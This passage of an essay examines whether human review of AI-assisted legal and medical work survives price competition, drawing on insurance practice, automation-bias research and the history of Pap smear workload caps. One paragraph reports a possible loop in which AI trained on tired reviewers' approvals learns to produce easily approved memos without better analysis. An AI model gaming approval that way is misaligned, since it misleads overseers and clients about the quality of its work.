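Professionals buy malpractice insurance, also called professional liability or errors and omissions insurance, to pay claims over negligent work. Much of the news about AI exclusions concerns general liability insurance, which instead covers things like bodily injury and property damage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes optional exclusions for generative AI that the main drafter of standard American policies introduced for general liability in January 2026. A lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management (2026) said that by July insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use them. These exclusions don't affect a law firm's malpractice policy.

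Malpractice insurers have been less consistent. In May 2026, Insurance Insider US found that AI exclusions were not yet widespread on lawyers' policies, although brokers had seen some sweeping ones. The insurer Hamilton had started adding exclusions to professional policies in 2024, and Berkley had drafted one for any claim arising from the use of AI. Most professional policies still didn't mention AI, and a few insurers were setting lower payment limits for AI-related claims. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies.

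Insurance for doctors seems to have changed less. The Doctors Company, a large physician-owned insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025, its chief operating officer said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). She added that some other insurers were introducing special terms for practices that relied heavily on AI.

A blanket exclusion for AI errors is a crude way to encourage review, because a firm loses coverage for them whether or not anyone checked the work. Making coverage conditional on review would encourage it more directly. One commentator in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* suggests that existing policies may already contain something like this condition. On this theory, a lawyer who files unverified AI work may not be performing a "legal service," in which case the policy wouldn't pay. Courts may not accept that, since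 failing to check one's work is an ordinary kind of negligence, which malpractice insurance is meant to cover.

Questions about human review are easier to find than insurance policy terms that require it. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that underwriters are starting to ask about staff training, AI policies and procedures for keeping a person involved. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* (2026) proposes asking accountants what human oversight they have for AI-assisted audit sampling. These questions are useful, but a firm with nominal review could answer them by describing an excellent procedure. An insurer could guard against this by also asking how long reviews take or how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.

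The broker EPIC surveyed 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of America's 200 largest law firms, and seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Most of the 13 planned to raise rates in 2026. EPIC links the planned rate increases to the rising cost of defending claims of every kind, so they do not show that insurers are charging firms more for unreviewed AI. Conflicts of interest remained the largest cause of claims.

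Other pricing evidence supports this view even less, and none of it shows a discount for firms that review properly. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* says lawyers' insurance rates are largely flat per attorney. *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Continue Growth Amid Emerging Risks*, an account of a report by the rating agency AM Best, describes intense competition for law firms on price and coverage limits, even though insurers in the group had about $107 of claims and expenses for every $100 of premium in 2025. The Law Gazette reports that new insurers are entering the UK market and forms are getting shorter.

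Insurers therefore face the same kind of competitive pressure they are supposed to counteract. An insurer that demands review logs may lose a law firm to a rival that asks only for a two-page form. Insurers also have little data for setting premiums. The insurer Chubb warns brokers that AI losses won't be labelled as such and will look like ordinary professional negligence, fraud or data breaches. If claim files don't record whether anyone reviewed the draft, an insurer can't work out how much review reduces losses.

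Insurers have one strong reason to keep trying to preserve human review. Unlike a mistake by a single careless associate, an error in a widely used AI tool could produce hundreds of claims at once, which Lyons identifies as a central difficulty in pricing AI risk.

### Errors that never come back

The weakest assumption in this view is that firms bear the consequences of their own errors. The classic evidence against it comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched a sample of more than 30,000 patient records with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients whom negligent care had injured, and eight of them had filed a claim. The rate was about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the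 state.

The study also estimated that there were 7.6 negligent injuries statewide for every malpractice claim. Far fewer than one in eight of those injuries led to a claim, however, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries didn't meet the study's definition of negligence. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique from the insurer The Doctors Company, emphasizes the same mismatch, noting that the reviewers found no evidence of medical injury in 26 of 51 claims. If careful and careless doctors both get sued, even doctors who greatly fear lawsuits can get little reward for being careful.

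These hospital records are four decades old, and the rate for contracts or tax returns could be quite different. The American Medical Association reports in *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb* that the share of physicians sued each year fell from an average of 7.4% between 1991 and 2005 to 1.8% in 2024. Safer care could explain some of the fall, as could laws that made suing harder. The Doctors Company (2025) credits the legal reforms of the early 2000s with keeping claim frequency flat for two decades, though it now sees an increase. Premiums have kept rising anyway, so they are a poor guide to how carefully a particular doctor works.

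The table shows how much this matters for the invented firm, where a review costs $200 and catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error does $50,000 of harm.

| What comes back to the firm | Average loss per uncaught error | Firm stops reviewing below |
|---|---|---|
| Every error, at full cost | $50,000 | 0.67% |
| One error in five, at full cost | $10,000 | 3.3% |
| One in five, with a $25,000 liability cap | $5,000 | 6.7% |
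| One in five, with insurance paying all but $10,000 | $2,000 | 16.7% |
| 1.53% of errors, at full cost | $765 | 44% |

The insurance row assumes that the premium doesn't depend on claims or review. If so, insurance makes the firm less careful, so it matters a great deal whether insurers can observe review and set premiums accordingly. The table also leaves out reputation, discipline and the time a firm spends defending itself, all of which would lower the thresholds. At the Harvard claim rate, the thresholds would have to fall a long way.

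A cap set by contract has the same effect, as when an accountant's engagement letter limits what a client can recover. So does a lack of assets, because a small firm with $30,000 in the bank and no insurance can't lose much more than $30,000, however much its documents harm clients. Poor clients may not sue at all. A tenant who loses $4,000 because of a bad lease review is unlikely to pursue the firm if a lawyer would charge $15,000 to do it.

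Large commercial work is different because clients can afford to sue and their losses are large enough to justify it. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that nine of the 13 insurers in EPIC's survey had set aside money for at least one claim above $100 million in the previous two years. Nearly all the claims of that size came from transactions. Trusts and estates work also leads to many claims, even though a faulty will can take a long time to come to light. In the same survey, 77% of the insurers put it among the three areas that produced the most claims. Liability is therefore likely to protect review of a company merger or a rich family's trust far more than review of a tenant's lease.

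## Two further views: review becomes a signature, or some review should end

A firm can keep a licensed person's name on every document while that person reads less and less of each one. Several researchers expect this to happen even at firms that mean to review properly, because people are bad at checking a machine that is usually right. Others conclude from much of the same evidence that human review should end for some tasks.

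### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. She calls an operator who had only limited control over the failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her or predict that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had turned off automatic emergency braking and was relying on Vasquez instead. Elish wrote before the criminal case ended, and Vasquez later got three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors declined to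 charge Uber, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. The authorities say she was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was looking at work messages. The investigators also criticized Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its drivers. Elish's argument can apply even when the operator is at fault, because it requires only a mismatch between control and blame. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, yet it faced no charges.

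American aviation rules create a similar mismatch. They make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and that wording hasn't changed in decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying. A partner who signs AI drafts could likewise be fully responsible for documents they had little time to read and little say in producing.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case is much easier to blame, because looking up the case would have revealed the error. The firm can then discipline the lawyer and leave the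 workload that caused the problem unchanged.

### Rules that require a person

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human involvement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

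Green first objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask. Having a person rubber-stamp each decision is enough to get around a ban on "solely" automated ones. Discretion helps only if people override the machine in the right cases, and they often choose the wrong ones. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. None of the policies that called for "meaningful" involvement defined it precisely. Some suggested explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the reviewer, but in experiments explanations have led people to trust even incorrect recommendations.

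His second objection is that the promise of a human check makes officials comfortable with tools they should have rejected, then shifts blame from the leaders who bought the tool to the staff who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief, who had earlier admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation."

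Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer when the decision is made, so a reviewer has little to check the algorithm against. His pessimism therefore seems to apply best to professional predictions, such as a medical prognosis or an estimate of future loan losses, and much less to checking whether a quotation is accurate. Even among predictions, he cites the exception of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

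### The irony of automation

The psychological argument is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when computers take over routine control. Designers automate the work because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks often include rare emergencies, which take more skill than the routine work did, and operators no longer get the practice that maintained their skill. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and need more training.

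Watching the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can sign a draft without noticing what it says.

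Bainbridge also called checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the operator. A plant installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look broadly acceptable.

Professional review is easier than running a plant in that it allows more time to think. Some reactor failures develop within seconds, whereas a contract can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A firm that gives its reviewers ten minutes per document removes that advantage.

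### How overseeing AI wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, tool use and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They start to treat fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Because they no longer do the task themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

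They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce more summaries of that kind. A legal research tool trained this way might get better at writing memos that partners approve without improving its legal analysis.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but don't measure it. Their evidence that people lose skills is more substantial but uneven. It includes users' own reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That study is weak evidence about a lawyer with twenty years' experience, but it may be more relevant to trainees, who could start reviewing AI drafts before they have learned to write their own.

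If this account is right, review will weaken even where nobody is trying to save money. A public hospital with a generous budget could employ enough physicians, give each plenty of time and still find after two years that they were missing errors they used to catch.

### Whether better tools and training can restore real review

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that firms can fix this with better interfaces, training and schedules, and they propose many measures. Reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the AI's, regularly do the task without AI, take compulsory breaks and rotate between jobs. Software could check whatever needs no judgment and group related actions so that a person can assess them together. Employers could plant known errors, track whether review times are falling, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Reviewers also shouldn't benefit when the work gets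 approved, which would rule out many partners in small firms.

Bainbridge suggested some of this in 1983, including a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers rejected that idea. But she warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Planted errors carry a similar risk. A firm could reduce it by telling reviewers about each planted error afterwards and reporting the AI's real error rate separately. The firm would also have to remove every planted error before the document reached the client.

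Some of these measures are fairly cheap. By the OpenAI benchmark figures used earlier, an expert could review about 4.4 AI drafts in an eight-hour day or write about 1.2 documents by hand, so working without AI one day in ten would cut output by about 7%. Adding one test document for every fifty real ones would increase the number of reviews by 2%. A firm that already pays for a 109-minute review could probably afford both, but one that has cut review to ten minutes has little reason to pay for a test that would expose it.

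It is less clear how well the measures work. Green cites evidence that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still reasoned worse when some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. The trial couldn't show how much the course had helped. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures and design can themselves add to the problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

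Before a government agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee the tool, and then get public approval. A hospital could adopt the first part by testing whether its radiologists catch the software's errors before it counts their review as a safeguard, but few professional firms would want to seek public approval for their software.

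### The case for ending some reviews

Green thinks an algorithm should decide mostly or entirely by itself when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He thinks too much human involvement in those cases could make the decisions worse.

Some physicians and technology investors expect this to apply to much of medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians working with or without it, in tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. In one trial they cite, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days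 under standard care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes this evidence and its limits, mainly that most of the studies used simulated cases.

They also claim that a physician who checks a better AI will usually make its results worse, which they base partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. The break-even formula given earlier leaves this possibility out, because it counts the errors a reviewer catches but not the ones a reviewer adds. Let *f* be the chance that a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

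*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose the invented firm's reviewer catches 60% of errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct documents. At a 2% error rate, a thousand documents contain twenty errors. The reviewer removes twelve and adds about ten, so eighteen remain. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer removes six of ten errors and again adds about ten, leaving fourteen, more than the AI made. Review does more harm than good when the AI's error rate is below about 1.6%, even if the reviewer works for free. This assumes that all errors are equally serious.

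The result depends heavily on how the person and the AI work together. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, mentions a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than doctors or ChatGPT alone, while the reverse order gave worse results. Firms might therefore be able to improve a harmful review by redesigning it instead of dropping it.

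Review also takes time and money, which matters most to people who currently get no professional help. In the earlier price example, an AI draft cost $436 with full review and $40 with a glance. A tenant who can't afford $436 has to choose between the $40 draft and no draft. Campaigners for wider access to legal help made a similar argument before AI was involved. In 2022 the nonprofit Upsolve sued New York's attorney general so that trained volunteers without law licenses could give free advice to people facing debt-collection lawsuits. The argument is stronger if AI is at least as accurate as the lawyers it would replace. Kahn reports a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which lawyers scored 69% on legal research questions and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. The test left out several of the best-known legal tools.

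Most physicians oppose ending their own review of AI's work. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The head of the American Medical Association said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop." The physician Vinay Prasad, by contrast, thinks it is "absolutely possible" that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than a doctor using AI.

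Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla, one of the essay's four authors, has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which his co-author Neal Khosla runs. Physicians are defending their own work.

The better objections concern what physicians do besides getting the answer right. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases but thinks patients will still value much of what a physician brings to a visit. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that a person must weigh the patient's circumstances and accept responsibility for treatment, however accurate AI becomes (as reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). These are good reasons to keep a physician involved in choosing a treatment, but weaker reasons to have one confirm every blood test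 result.

### What would replace the individual check

Most people who want to end some reviews propose substitutes. The usual ones are testing the system before use, having people review a sample of its work, monitoring what happens to clients or patients, and having a second model check the first.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how a hospital could organize some of this using five levels of clinical autonomy, from software that only provides information to software that manages care adaptively. The important boundary for review is between the third level, where the software prepares an order and a clinician must approve it for that patient, and the fourth, where the software can act within set limits without approval for each case.

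Before crossing that boundary, the hospital would record what the system may do and under what conditions. It would also write a safety case, a document that states the remaining risks and links the system's authority to evidence from where the hospital uses the system. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce or suspend that authority. Liu and Liu do not argue that hospitals should cross the boundary, and they say their scheme still needs independent testing.

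The substitutes would work much better for some tasks than for others. Blood sugar readings show within days whether an insulin dose is right, so a clinic could notice a faulty system quickly. A defect in a will might go unnoticed for thirty years, and by then the same system could have written thousands more defective wills. Monitoring outcomes is almost useless for wills, so a law firm would have to rely on testing and sampled review.

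Medicine isn't yet set up for care without a clinician. The medical reference service epocrates points out that insurers have no payment category for it, and that regulation and liability rules are also based on human supervision.

### Rare failures and shared errors

A system can make fewer errors than a person and still do more harm. Suppose professionals make 400 errors in 10,000 cases and each error costs $5,000, for a total of $2 million. An AI system makes only 200 errors in the same cases. Of these, 195 also cost $5,000 each, but the other five cost $500,000 each, so the total is about $3.5 million, roughly 75% more than for the professionals.

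Testing before use could easily miss the problem. A severe failure happens in one case in 2,000, so a test on 500 typical cases would have about a 78% chance of finding none. The firm would need about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Typical test cases may also be too tidy. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* cites MIT research in which typos, extra white space and changes of tone significantly reduced AI's clinical accuracy. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 survey of the evidence in *Nature Medicine*, makes the related point that strong results on written cases do not establish that a system is safe for real patients.

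A second model might not help with the most harmful errors. Suppose it catches 90% of the ordinary errors but misses the same five severe ones as the first model. Only about 25 errors would then get through, compared with 400 for the professionals, but the harm would still be about $2.6 million. On a test that counted only errors, the two models together would look sixteen times better than the professionals.

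Supporters of autonomous AI can reply that professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, and that human review helps only if the reviewer would catch these five. Some severe errors are obvious, such as a dose a hundred times too high, but a simple automatic limit would also stop that. Others might look reasonable to a tired physician. A firm that wanted to end routine review could keep human review for the cases where an error would do the most damage and test more heavily for such errors, but it would need to identify those cases in advance.

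### Where the four views disagree

The four views conflict on fact as well as policy. They differ on what happened when earlier professions came under cost pressure, whether reviewers catch errors, who bears the losses, and which rules change what firms do. The share of errors that reviewers catch affects all the other answers. Losing review to price competition would do serious harm if reviewers catch most AI errors, but if they catch very few, liability may only preserve an expensive formality, and ending it could leave clients better off.

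| Question | Competition removes review | Liability preserves review | Only the signature survives | Some review should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did past cost pressure do? | Firms cut review until a rule stopped all of them | Firms kept review where errors cost them money | Professionals kept signing but examined less | Firms dropped some checks without increasing harm |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Yes, if they have time | Yes, if they pay for carelessness | Less often as the AI improves | On some tasks, too few to make up for the errors they add |
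| Who bears the losses? | Mostly clients and third parties | Mostly the firm and its insurer | Clients, and the person who signed | Clients, including those who can't afford reviewed work |
| Which rules change behavior? | Rules that raise every firm's costs at once | Negligence law, licensing and insurance terms | Rules that test for real examination | Rules that require proof of safety before and during use |

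## Pap smear laboratories: review lost to price competition and restored by a workload cap

In the 1980s, some American laboratories read Pap smears so quickly and cheaply that their human review had little value. A federal limit on how many slides one person may read in a day later restored some of that value. The case is the closest historical parallel to AI-assisted professional work. Patients couldn't see how carefully anyone had examined their slides, and errors could take years to surface. Machines later took over part of the reading, and regulators had to decide how much people should still do.

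### How a laboratory reads a smear

A Pap smear is a screening test for cervical cancer and the abnormal cells that precede it. A doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognize abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope. In the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, the inventor of one screening machine described the job as finding as few as ten bad cells among 300,000. Only two or three slides in a hundred contain any. A pathologist checks suspicious slides, but usually nobody rechecks a slide the cytotechnologist has called normal.

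A smear can miss a lesion because the sample didn't include the abnormal cells or because the reader overlooked them. Cervical cancer develops slowly and usually causes no symptoms at first, so a missed lesion often goes unnoticed until the next smear catches it. CDC's 1997 report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* calculates that if a laboratory misses a quarter of lesions, three consecutive annual smears will all miss the same lesion only 1.6% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Repeat screening protects patients, but it also means that a careless laboratory rarely learns of its errors.

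Robin Sealander, a 26-year-old Californian, had a negative smear in late 1985 after two earlier negative ones. Four months later, another physician could see her cancer with the naked eye, and she died 15 months after that. Her father sued the laboratory and her former gynecologist. A pathologist testified that the last sample may have been inadequate and that the laboratory should have asked for another. The parties settled out of court.

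### One-dollar smears

Doctors chose the laboratory, and California let them charge patients more than the laboratory charged, so doctors made a bigger profit by using a cheaper one. "In the past, the cheapest was the best," the head of cytology at UCLA's hospital told the newspaper in 1990. Some laboratories charged doctors as little as $1 a smear to win their orders for more expensive tests, while patients typically paid between $20 and $50.

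A dollar barely covered the cost of reading a slide. A cytotechnologist who earned $20,000 a year and read 100 slides a day for 240 days cost the laboratory about 83 cents a slide, before any other expenses. Faster reading lowered that cost. Some laboratories paid by the slide or set quotas of more than 200 a day, according to Ann Moriarty, a pathologist interviewed in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Reading 200 slides in eight hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each.

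California already barred laboratories from requiring cytotechnologists to read more than 75 slides a day, but cytotechnologists could volunteer to read more, and per-slide pay gave them a reason to. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, the president of their state association estimated that about 150 cytotechnologists in the Los Angeles area held two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. He said that when money was on offer, "we can even convince ourselves that we are doing a good job."

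Price competition and a shortage of cytotechnologists both contributed. About 20% of cytotechnologist positions in the state were empty, and only nine students were in training. But low pay helped cause the shortage, and a laboratory charging $1 per smear could hardly raise wages.

### What inspectors found at Central Pathology

Central Pathology Services, in Tarzana, California, processed about 2,600 smears a day, more than half of all those done in Southern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests* reported that the laboratory required full-time cytotechnologists to read 100 slides a day and paid them $1 for each additional slide. A federal inspection in January 1989 found an error rate as high as 12% in a sample of 1,258 smears. State inspectors reread 1,103 smears in March and alleged 234 errors, or 21%. The state ordered the laboratory to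 shut down in April.

The 21% figure covers errors of every kind, not only missed signs of disease. The laboratory had missed possible signs of disease in 143 of the 1,103 slides, according to a correction attached to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure on Pap Smear Standards Advances* (1989). The newspaper had first reported that the laboratory wrongly cleared those 143 slides of any sign of cancer. The state's reviewers found conditions that often precede cancer and need follow-up in 123 cases, and they found no cancers. Some of the other errors may have involved slides that were blank or had too few cells, since the state's health director accused the laboratory of reporting results for such slides. The laboratory denied that charge and disputed the state's findings.

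It also isn't a false-negative rate, which is the share of abnormal smears that a laboratory calls normal. In the CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and rereading the other 980 turns up five more. The false-negative rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, although the laboratory was wrong about only 0.5% of its smears. The CDC puts the lowest achievable rate for manual reading at about 5% and says a rate above 20% may indicate a problem. The reported figures don't include how many abnormal smears Central Pathology caught, so its false-negative rate can't be calculated.

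The state also had little to compare the laboratory with. When the health director announced the 21% figure, he said he was sending inspectors to ten other laboratories to learn their error rates. The evidence that Central Pathology missed many abnormalities is fairly strong, since two inspections both indicated it, but it is unclear how much worse the laboratory was than its competitors.

The laboratory said its inspection record had been perfect until then, so earlier inspections evidently hadn't revealed these problems. It later wrote to nearly 15,000 doctors offering free rereading of five years of smears, and the doctors could decide whether to tell their patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. The state sued for more than $3 million. If the laboratory processed 700,000 smears in each of those five years, the claim came to less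 than a dollar a smear, a much lighter penalty than losing the business.

### The 1988 law

Congress had passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) before the Tarzana closure. The law followed a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* series on faulty laboratory testing that won its reporter, Walt Bogdanich, a Pulitzer Prize. Regulators began enforcing the new rules in September 1992.

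CLIA's workload cap allows one person to read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Someone who reads for only four hours may read 50. Readers therefore have an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Because the cap applies to the reader, a laboratory can't get around it with a bonus or a willing employee, as it could in California. Laboratories also may not treat 100 as a performance target.

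Each cytotechnologist also has a personal workload limit, which a supervising pathologist sets from that person's record and reconsiders every six months. That record includes the results of rereading at least 10% of the slides the person called negative. If 300 of the 12,000 slides a cytotechnologist reads in six months are abnormal, one who misses 20% of them makes 60 errors, and a perfect 10% recheck would find about six. One who misses 5% makes 15 errors, and the recheck would find one or two. The supervisor has some chance of telling the two apart, but 54 of the weaker reader's 60 errors would still be reported as negative.

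Inspectors visit laboratories at least every two years, and federal contractors reread at least 100 specimens at those selected for closer review. If a cytotechnologist exceeds the workload limit, the laboratory has to reread everything that person screened that day. Regulators can suspend a laboratory's certificate or stop its Medicare payments.

### What the cap changed

Regulation changed the economics of Pap smears before CLIA's final rules took effect. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported a federal limit of 80 slides a day, lower than the 100 that followed. Federal officials had already dropped nine cytology laboratories from government payment programs. Fewer laboratories were using smears to attract other business, and prices were rising. Salaries for slide readers in the Los Angeles area had risen from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years. At $50,000 and 80 slides a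 day, reading cost about $2.60 a slide, compared with 83 cents in the earlier example. A laboratory charging $1 a smear would have lost money at that rate, but the increase was small compared with the $20 to $50 that patients paid.

The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons that quality has risen since 1988, and much more effective than the proficiency tests that readers take, but she concedes that officials chose the limits "without any scientific backing." Federal inspectors found serious deficiencies in 44% of the laboratories they examined in 1989–1990 and 38% in 1995–1996, but they chose some of those laboratories because of complaints, so the fall is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

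Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when few cases are abnormal. The laboratory in the CDC's example was right in 99.5% of cases but missed a fifth of the abnormal smears. A Rhode Island hospital temporarily closed its cytology laboratory in 1993 after a bad federal survey, then had almost 30,000 smears reread. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases, but that result is less reassuring than it seems. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a lawyer who checks AI drafts that are nearly always correct.

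The personal limits seem to have become mostly a formality. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector interviewed by Paxton, estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had theirs set at the maximum. He had also never seen a laboratory catch its own staff reading too many slides. Inspectors could enforce a fixed number with a calculator, but laboratories judged how much each person could handle.

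### Objections about cost and access

Critics argued that making smears safer would make them more expensive, so some women would stop having them. This is a serious objection, because most American women who die of cervical cancer have never had a smear or haven't had one in the past five years.

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) tested the argument with a simulation. If everyone kept coming for smears, reducing the share of abnormal smears that laboratories missed from 15% to 5% would prevent invasive cancer in 66 of every 100,000 women. If higher prices moderately reduced access, the number would fall to 11. Depending on which published assumptions were used, the rules could greatly reduce cancer or greatly increase it. The paper recommended delaying the rules until better data on error rates were available.

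Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) warned that the long fall in cervical cancer deaths might soon reverse, but deaths continued to fall. The American Cancer Society put annual deaths at about 7,000 around 1990 and expected 4,900 in 1997, and the figure is now about 4,360. These figures are good evidence against a disaster, but they don't show that the cap saved lives, because deaths had been falling for decades before the law and testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancers came into use after it.

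Mahkorn (1995), in *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, objected to CLIA as a whole, citing an official estimate that it added $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion a year to the cost of tests in doctors' offices. Most of that cost came from regulating simple tests such as throat swabs, so it is an argument against the law's breadth more than against its limit on slides. Mahkorn's stronger point is that regulators could already have closed the worst laboratories under a 1967 law, though a fixed cap made violations easier to prove.

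### Machines that clear slides

The cap made readers scarcer and more expensive, which increased demand for machines. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, as a primary screener. It scans each slide and scores the likelihood of an abnormality. The laboratory can report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of those successfully scanned, as negative "without human eyes examining the slide" (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009, *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). People read the rest, and the system selects 15% of the negatives for a second look.

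By the definition used here, AutoPap was autonomous for up to a quarter of a laboratory's slides, which was a fixed limit. The laboratory openly removed human review from those slides with a regulator's permission. Evidence also supported the choice of slides. In one 2002 study cited by Pantanowitz and colleagues, the machine ranked every slide with a high-grade lesion or cancer in the top two-fifths.

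### Image-assisted screening and the half-slide rule

With other machines, a person still looked at every slide but examined less of it. Hologic's ThinPrep imager, approved in 2003, directs the cytotechnologist to the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those parts look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, the cytotechnologist must read the whole slide manually. This is exception review within each slide, and it cuts the area examined on a negative slide by about 70%.

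The FDA let one person screen up to 200 slides a day with this system and 170 with a FocalPoint version that arrived about five years later. Moriarty told Paxton that most studies found image assistance raised productivity by 30% to 50%, so doubling the limit far exceeded the measured gain. She had heard rumors of owners telling staff to finish 200 slides before going home, but she knew of nobody who did this.

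Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count slides that needed both kinds of reading. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter:

0.5 × (image-assisted only) + 1 × (manual only) + 1.5 × (both) ≤ 100.

If one slide in five needs a full reading after the image-assisted one, the average slide counts as 0.7 of a slide and the daily limit falls from 200 to 142. Difficult slides therefore get more time, but a slide that gets a full reading uses three times as much of the day's allowance as one called negative after the image-assisted reading. In a laboratory that pushes for volume, this gives readers a reason not to look further.

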